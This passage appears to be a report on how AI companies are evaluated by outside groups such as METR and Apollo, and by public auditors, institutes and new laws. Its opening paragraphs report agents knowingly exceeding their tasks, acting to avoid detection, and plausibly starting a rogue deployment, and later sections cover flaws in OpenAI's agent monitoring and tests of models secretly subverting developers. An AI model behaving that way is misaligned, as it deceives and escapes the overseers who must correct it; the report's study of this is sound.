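METR concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It also drew on a collection of cases in which agents had misbehaved, 44 of them according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary. METR's running list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on what it did to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent knowingly exceeded its task and also acted to avoid detection. In five of the cases on the list, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

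A shared list like this is a useful addition to institutional memory, because behaviour that looks like a fluke at one company may turn up at several others. It cannot show how common such behaviour is, because it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

METR made concessions to get the companies' cooperation. Any company could leave the study without public notice until it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR writes that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR could compare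 them privately, but the public learned little about which company was doing better.

The study also included a closer look at Anthropic. David Rein, a METR researcher, worked inside the company as a "red-teamer", someone who looks for weaknesses by thinking like an attacker. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise, which began separately from the wider study. The red-teaming may have helped METR test the company's description of its safeguards, whereas at the other three companies METR had to rely more on what staff chose to tell it.

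### Longer work on narrower subjects

Two more investigations ran through the summer and autumn, on considerably different terms. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| Investigation | People | Time | What the investigators could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | Three | Six days on site | A full report, with redactions that they could usually describe |
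| Monitoring system (OpenAI) | Two | 21 July to 11 August | A broad summary, with redactions that they could not disclose independently |
| Pace of research (Anthropic) | A small team | 11 weeks | A full report, with redactions that they could disclose |

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the work on monitoring. The two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and they used company devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only the summary is public.

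These terms protect secrets but make the auditors a poor backup for OpenAI's own records. If OpenAI lost or ignored the 61 pages, outsiders would have little more than the summary and what two people could remember and were allowed to repeat.

METR learned a lot from its longer stay at Anthropic, and its findings surprised its own staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, whereas METR arrived at about two times.

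Mowshowitz thought METR should have expected this, since people inside the companies had been saying so for some time. But METR had good reason to doubt companies that profit from a reputation for rapid progress, and it could test the claim only once it had the internal scores. The estimate is still uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the scores. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

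Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's understanding of what might slow progress changed several times during the assessment, and that METR was still not confident in its conclusion about this. If METR had stopped after a week, it might have published one of the views it abandoned during the longer assessment.

### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would bring in outside evaluators to work alongside its staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

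On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations:

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind; a further test of its monitoring, with details still under discussion | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
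| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate; in 2027, how the results affect decisions to release a model | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The training run that METR will examine uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. METR can decide what to look for and how to test for it. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, noted by Mother Jones, that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed in October.

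Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Because each claim could be false, testing them is closer to a true audit than a general invitation to look around. Apollo's first report will cover the claim about training, and its second will cover the other three.

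The evidence for this work includes training code and data, records of some training processes, and intermediate versions of models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo may use it only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible. It can also redact the evidence behind a conclusion before publication, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect what they can judge for themselves.

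Contact with staff is more restricted. Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees on a list OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They also can't publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

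The confirmation rule has some merit, because it prevents one employee's mistaken remark from appearing in a report as fact. It is a problem when the remark is correct but hard to document. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody looks at a certain alarm any more. Apollo could try to prove this from the alarm's records, if they are within Apollo's scope. Otherwise it would have to ask the company to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself.

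Critics say that this is far from employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read staff discussions on OpenAI's Slack. She said that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team, and contrasts the agreements with METR's standard from October, which said that outside researchers should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had picked credible partners and welcomed the agreements, but he too concluded that they fall short of Altman's promise.

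OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord on AI of September 2026.

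The critics are right about the promise. An employee can read a colleague's message, follow it up the same afternoon and discover a problem nobody had asked about, which Apollo's team cannot do. But OpenAI's defence has some merit, because examining a well-chosen claim against four months of evidence may teach the public more than broad access with no clear question. Narrow agreements work least well for finding problems nobody expects. Before July, for example, an assessor with a carefully worded scope might well have had no reason to ask whether separate agents were communicating with one another.

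### Where Anthropic's pledge stands

Anthropic began to carry out its own promise a month before OpenAI signed its agreements. On 15 October it said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remain off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

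Anthropic's arrangement with METR differs most from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo in staff contact. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less information but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Anthropic is also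 working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The terms are therefore negotiable, and a company could loosen or tighten them in the next agreement. METR's study of Anthropic's pace of research is separate from the embedded programme, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced by ETV Bharat, so it does not show how the new arrangement works in practice.

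### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff does little to help an auditor if the staff are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three employees who worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

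The three allege that OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he was given no further details. Balesni says the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In an open letter, the three warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues less willing to speak freely.

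OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company describes "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter mentioned. It denies firing them for raising concerns and says many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. It declined to give details, saying it usually keeps employment matters private.

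Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot properly disclose, and the three may be right that their contact with METR counted against them. Either way, an engineer who does not know exactly what her former colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an approved assessor and protecting anyone who follows it. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would also reduce the fear.

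The dismissals also removed two people who had studied the attack from inside the company. If they knew things that nobody had recorded, OpenAI now knows less about the incident, whoever is right about the cause.

### Few evaluators, and the resources they depend on

The same names recur in these investigations. Wijk and Cotra led the Frontier Risk Report and then were two of the three members of the Hugging Face team. While they were at OpenAI, another METR researcher was examining the company's monitoring system. METR began its study of Anthropic before the Hugging Face team had finished, and has since placed six people at Anthropic and agreed to do more work at OpenAI.

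This concentration lets experience carry over from one study to the next. Because METR had met similar problems in its spring study, Wijk and colleagues could tell that their AI analysts' errors were not a one-off. But METR's capacity to investigate AI companies may depend heavily on a handful of people.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough even for one company. In comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR has one person for roughly every 5,000 AI agents working on Anthropic's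 busiest internal platform in August. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is more enthusiastic and hopes the arrangement will become standard. Both views are reasonable, since six people can find important problems without being able to show that none remain.

METR's policy is to take no payment from companies for such assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat audits. But it does accept free use of the companies' models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days at OpenAI. OpenAI also controlled how quickly they could work. At their request, it raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the last visit. An uncooperative company could have refused, and the investigators would have read far less. An independent fund for computing power would help with the cost, but not if the company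 insisted that its data stay on its own systems.

Goodfire, by contrast, studies the internal workings of models and will use its tools to help OpenAI improve its training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a future sale still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

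### Working inside and keeping a distance

These investigations support Naur's view that newcomers learn a system best by spending time with the people who know it. The Hugging Face team corrected its reading of a name on the third visit, and METR revised its picture of Anthropic's research several times in 11 weeks. Working from a distance would not have kept either group from making mistakes. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have argued that progress had not sped up apart from a single jump. That person would probably have been wrong, despite being entirely independent.

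But the evidence that closeness affects judgement is also strong, because it comes from the evaluators themselves. In both the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation, METR's researchers acknowledged that the need for good relations influenced how they handled drafts and redactions. At OpenAI, they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for telling readers about the pressure.

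The evaluators felt this pressure although OpenAI was not paying them. In Gujarat, a factory could influence its auditor by threatening to hire another. An AI company can do the same by declining to renew access, so paying evaluators from a central fund would not be enough. They would also need assurance that they would not lose access over an unwelcome report, which these voluntary agreements do not give them.

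Evaluators can still address this themselves by dividing the work. Those who work inside a company could gather and explain the evidence, while colleagues who have never worked there decide which redactions to dispute and how to word the conclusions. Those colleagues would need to see the unredacted report, so the company would have to agree to this at the start, before anyone knew the findings.

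## Public auditors, regulators and government AI institutes

Outside evaluators such as METR can work at an AI company only as long as the company allows it. A government can give a public body the legal right to inspect AI companies and pay its staff so that they do not depend on the companies they examine. But the government can also cut that body's budget, replace its head or tell it to stop publishing.

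### What public bodies may demand

National audit offices check how governments spend money and run their programmes. Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President of the Netherlands Court of Audit, said in a speech (Irrgang, 2021) that his office audits every ministry's annual report, and that he expected algorithms to become part of this daily work because ministries use them to carry out policy. An audit office normally has a legal right to the records of the departments it audits, but that right does not usually cover the files of a private company that sells those departments software.

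The EU's AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand a developer's technical documents, test the model, and appoint independent experts to help. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Government AI institutes test frontier models and advise ministers, but they generally lack such powers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rely on companies' consent. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's main contact in government, not as an independent evaluator. In May 2026, CAISI extended its testing agreements, which already covered Anthropic and OpenAI,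 to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Companies may still find it hard to refuse voluntary testing. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer argued in June 2026 that a new federal testing programme, though officially voluntary, was already working as a licensing system. The administration had withdrawn public access to one Anthropic model and asked OpenAI to restrict one of its own, and nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. Such pressure can get testers access for a while, but it doesn't give them a lasting right to it or set a standard for developers to meet.

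### The Dutch audits of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit was among the first to examine government algorithms in detail. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) concluded that ministers needed to scrutinise complex automated systems more closely. The Court also developed a framework for auditing these systems, because the government had no list of basic requirements. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, ethics, and general computer controls such as who can log in and make changes. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, in the INTOSAI Journal, presented the Dutch work to other countries' audit offices and explained that they had few guidelines of their own.

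The Court then applied the framework to nine algorithms, and three passed on every point (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). One matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations, one checked benefit payments, and one helped decide whether people were medically fit to drive. The last shows that a system can pass even when its decisions matter a great deal to the people concerned.

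The other six failed for several reasons:

- Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The bodies with weak computer controls included those that handled housing benefits, state pensions and COVID-19 support for businesses.
- The police did not check for bias in a system that forecast where and when incidents were likely.
- The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly.

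The identity office's failure is the closest to a loss of institutional memory. Like AccComp's accountants, the office was responsible for results it could not check. It had not secured a way to use whatever its supplier knew.

The Netherlands Court of Audit explains in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that it used a risk analysis to choose the nine. They were not a random sample, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms were unsafe. The Court also warned against simply switching faulty algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, civil servants had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

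The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on their shortcomings. The Court found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because those responses seemed at odds with her intentions. An audit office can publish such a disagreement and put it before parliament, but it generally cannot order a department to change its software.

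The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports on a broader survey two years later. Seventy organisations said they used or had used 433 AI systems, 167 of them still experimental. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and had listed only 5 percent, about 22 systems, in the public register of algorithms. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The survey went into less depth than the Court's 2022 work, because the organisations described their own systems and the Court did not test all 433.

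The US Government Accountability Office found a similar gap in the records. It reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 federal agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, and that 15 of the 20 lists contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Auditors can't check whether anyone understands a system if they don't know it exists.

### Skills for auditing machine learning

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK first published their joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020 and have since updated it. They warn that developers tend to focus on a numerical measure of performance and may neglect fairness, transparency and the law. They also warn that an agency without its own specialists may buy a system from consultants and run it without understanding it well enough to maintain it.

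The guide distinguishes basic audits from thorough ones. For a basic audit, auditors need to understand the main principles of machine learning well enough to review the agency's documents. A thorough audit also requires them to read the code, use the right software and run their own tests. An office that has lost its few programmers could therefore keep producing basic audits, and readers of its reports might not notice that it could no longer do thorough ones.

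The bodies that audit offices examine are also short of skills. When the UK's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies for a 2024 report, 70 percent said that a lack of skills was a barrier to using AI. At such a body, the auditor may be the only person with the skills to question the supplier, or nobody may have them.

### Money, staff and pay at the institutes

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would give it $20 million a year. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes CAISI will eventually need close to $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost.

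The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, AISI, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. AISI said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission put the AI Office at more than 125 people that year, but these included lawyers and policy staff, and only one of the office's five original units dealt with AI safety.

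The difference in funding matters because specialists are expensive. If each one costs an institute $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power. The law also limits what governments can offer. In 2025 the salary cap for most US civil servants was $195,200. AISI advertised research jobs that year at between £65,000 and £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but well below what a leading AI company can pay.

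Hatheway writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI had trouble recruiting because of this. He wants it to attract talented people for limited "tours of duty" in government.

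Such tours would bring in recent industry experience, which a career official can't easily acquire. They would also cause rapid turnover. If everyone in a 100-person institute stayed for two years, it would have to replace about 50 people a year, and the average member would have been there for one year. Turnover was the larger cause of forgetting among the ambulance companies, so an institute staffed this way would need a permanent core of staff to preserve the test methods and train each new group.

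### CAISI in 2026

The centre lost two heads in a few months. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to Associated Press. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* names him as Collin Burns and cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told reporters that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start, according to ExecutiveGov, so his departure alone is weak evidence of turmoil. But the department expected to name a new director within weeks, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. Arvind Raman, who runs its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was filling in.

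Burns's removal is well established, but the evidence for a stop-work order is much weaker, and the order remains unconfirmed. Hyperdimensional said in June that CAISI's staff had "reportedly" been under such an order for much of the period after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and that they could not even communicate with other agencies. Its writer knows the administration from the inside, but he was passing on a report and gave no document or named witness. CAISI also announced its agreements with three more developers in early May, so any order probably did not stop all work the whole time.

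There is clearer evidence that the centre stopped publishing. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, dates the White House order to June and says the work moved into a classified process. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. In November, Associated Press confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research and reported that in August Congress had begun asking why.

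There is good reason to keep a report secret when it explains how to use a model in a cyberattack. But the public and other testers then cannot see the findings either. The knowledge remains only in files that few people may open and in the memories of staff at a centre that some staff have already left.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press, anonymously, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials will alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since an agency that a president cares about tends to get more resources and more interference. The government has renamed the centre CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

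### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology, so that they would not have to rely on the president's experts or on lobbyists. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the two parties, oversaw it. The office produced about 750 reports on subjects from nuclear war to medical technology before Congress closed it.

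In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, stopped funding the office, and it closed that September. It had cost about $22 million a year, or very roughly $45 million in today's money, which is more than four times CAISI's annual funding. Critics had complained that its studies took too long, sometimes two years, and that other bodies could do the work. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office by funding it, but it has not.

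The reports are still online, but the closure broke up the group that wrote them. Those people could have told a committee which conclusions still held or whom to ask about a new question. In Naur's terms, the texts remain, but the team that had the theory is gone. If an AI institute closed, its successor would be in a similar position, except that the institute's texts would go out of date much sooner.

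GAO took over part of the work. It began technology assessments as a trial in 2002, and in 2019 set up a dedicated team for science, technology assessment and analytics. The team explains emerging technologies to Congress, sets out policy options and audits federal science programmes. Congress again has a permanent staff of specialists, in an agency that is harder to abolish than OTA was because it also audits the rest of the government.

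GAO did not replace OTA as a separate body that members of both parties steered together and that could study technologies no federal programme yet involved. An audit agency may also, by habit, be better at judging what a department has done than at imagining what a technology might do. In a 2019 review for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small advisory office, instead of rebuilding OTA. Congress went at least seven years without its own technology assessments and 24 years without a dedicated team. Neither OTA nor GAO's team was designed to test frontier models, so GAO could not simply take over CAISI's work if CAISI closed.

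### Who should audit, and how many people it takes

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared nine audit systems to determine which AI audits governments should carry out themselves. Eight were American systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The ninth was the EU's system for large online platforms.

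They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, including how uncertain and severe the risks were, how sensitive the information was, and how hard it was for an auditor to verify a company's claims. They used rough proxies for the factors, such as the number of Google News results for public concern and typical salaries for how rare the skills were. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and accounting 1.43. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing themselves in industries with high scores, while private auditors did most of it in industries with low scores.

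Stein and colleagues use this to derive a procedure for choosing an auditor. A government first asks whether the audit is critical, meaning that the risks are serious or poorly understood, the information is sensitive, or claims are costly to verify. If so, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. The government then asks who has the skills and capacity, or could build them efficiently, and picks the auditor that best fits both answers. For AI, this would put public bodies in charge of tests that involve national security or access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could handle company governance, most security audits and standard tests that need only a model's answers.

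The conclusion depends on how risky AI is, which the scores don't settle. Stein and colleagues give advanced AI a range from 1.7 to 2.86, from a little above accounting to higher than nuclear cybersecurity. A reader who thinks the risks of AI are modest could use the same procedure to justify leaving nearly all of the auditing to private firms. Stein and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison shows who does the auditing in each industry but not how well they do it. Aviation, for example, scores high and has a large public staff, but the FAA still did not understand MCAS.

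One estimate is that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. It is based on the number of public staff who do such work in other industries per dollar of industry revenue, scaled to the $25 billion American generative AI industry of 2024. Aviation, for example, has about 1,800 public staff for a $63 billion industry, or 29 per billion dollars, which would mean about 720 for AI.

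| Area | US public audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants' cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

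Stein and colleagues call these figures a first, simplistic estimate, and the appendices support that description. In the longer version of the paper, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), the nuclear calculation uses 36 staff and a market of $0.36 billion, which would be 100 staff per billion dollars, but the table gives 67. The figure for company accounts counts two SEC employees and leaves out the PCAOB, which has hundreds of staff and does the inspections. Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of work, because an AI company can double its sales without releasing more models.

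The appendices also contain an estimate that does not depend on revenue. Stein and colleagues suggest that within one to three years, four demanding kinds of test could each take 10 to 100 people a month for every new model or major update. The four kinds are attempts by experts to draw out dangerous knowledge, tests of tendencies such as deception, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. Together they would take 40 to 400 person-months. If companies released 15 such models a year, an invented but plausible number, the tests would occupy 50 to 500 people full-time.

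This range is wide, but both methods suggest that a few dozen people are probably too few. At $250,000 each, 300 specialists would cost $75 million a year. That is close to AISI's whole budget and to the amount Obernolte thought CAISI would need, and far above what CAISI has. A smaller institute could still do useful work if it tested only the most capable models, automated routine tests, or called on a pool of approved outside experts when several models arrived at the same time, as Stein and colleagues suggest.

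### Legal power, skill and political change

None of the three institutes combines strong legal powers with a large testing staff. The EU's AI Office can compel developers, under threat of a fine, to provide access to their models, but only part of its staff works on safety. AISI has many more technical people and considerably more money than CAISI, but it must ask for access, and a company that refused would face embarrassment rather than a fine. The auditing experiments suggest that legal powers achieve less without skilled staff to use them.

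Public bodies are more independent of companies than a private auditor whose client can replace it, but less independent of ministers. Ministers may want their country's AI industry to grow, or want no bad news before an election. Audit offices are better protected from this pressure. GAO, for example, answers to Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term, so no president can replace the head merely to change the findings. A testing institute inside a ministry usually has no such protection, as CAISI's year has shown.

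The trade-off for audit offices' protection is that they work slowly. The Dutch Court of Audit published its framework in January 2021 and its findings on nine algorithms 16 months later, by which time an AI company may have replaced its main model more than once. Government AI institutes can test a model before its release, and they need to because a late warning may be useless. Even they may struggle to write standards fast enough. Hyperdimensional suggested that a safety standard published in June 2026 could be irrelevant by September.

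Burns's dismissal points to a harder recruitment problem. If most people who can judge frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, a government that rules out anyone with that experience will have few qualified candidates. It could instead hire former company employees after a cooling-off period, as Brundage and colleagues propose for anyone who moves between companies and audit bodies.

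Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press story what government testing is for if companies also hire their own evaluators. Stein and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that public bodies should have a right to the auditors' information as well as the companies', because private firms learn most from inside access but don't always have a reason to share it. With that right, a public body could, for example, keep the full METR and Redwood report on OpenAI's monitoring system. A national audit office could then check every few years that the public body still has such reports and employs somebody who can explain them.

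## Laws and proposals for keeping auditors able to understand AI

An audit body can check whether its staff still understand an old report only if somebody wrote the report, kept it and trained the staff. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to make rules on these points. As of early December 2026, most of the rules were proposals or too new to have produced results, so they show what governments intend but provide little evidence of what works.

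### Records and the reasons behind decisions

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed record-keeping duties. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has to write technical documentation, keep it current and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the computing power used in training, and test results. It must also describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made".

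That wording lets the company decide which choices are key. A developer would probably have to explain, for example, why it trained a model to refuse certain questions about chemistry, but it might leave out two methods it had tried and abandoned, or an engineer's objection that later proved right. Staff may also write the explanation for the regulator months later and make the decision look tidier than it does in their messages from the time.

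For high-risk AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, the Act requires developers to keep documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, but automatic logs for a minimum of only six months. These rules do not apply yet. Once they do, someone investigating a two-year-old fault may find a description of how the system was supposed to work but no record of what it did. For general-purpose models, the Act's ten-year requirement covers only the copy of the documentation that a foreign developer's representative in the EU must hold. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, calls for every signatory to keep old versions of its documentation for ten years.

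California has put a similar duty on auditors. In September 2026 it became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. One of its two new laws, AB 1405, requires registered auditors to keep every audit report and the supporting documents for at least ten years. If a company lost its own files, the auditor would still have part of its history.

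But an auditor can't keep documents that the company never let it take away, and when METR's and Redwood's researchers worked at OpenAI, they had to use company devices that stayed in the building. The law also applies only to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it might not cover a voluntary investigation like METR's.

### Access and a duty to be audited

California's two laws do not require any company to be audited. By early June 2026, the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes these audits as the main difference between SB 315 and similar measures in California and New York.

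Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July. It would apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a release on Capitol Releases.

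Obernolte and Trahan had published a broader draft in June. Under that draft, licensed auditors would have examined large developers twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). They would have sent the director a report each time, giving a public body a growing record of every large developer.

The bill may not pass. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to committee the day it was introduced, and at the end of November its text was still changing. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass "the summer bill", which could mean either version, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

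One dispute is over whether a federal law should override state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including outside audits. This could have stopped Illinois or California from adding stricter duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, that would let more protective state laws stand.

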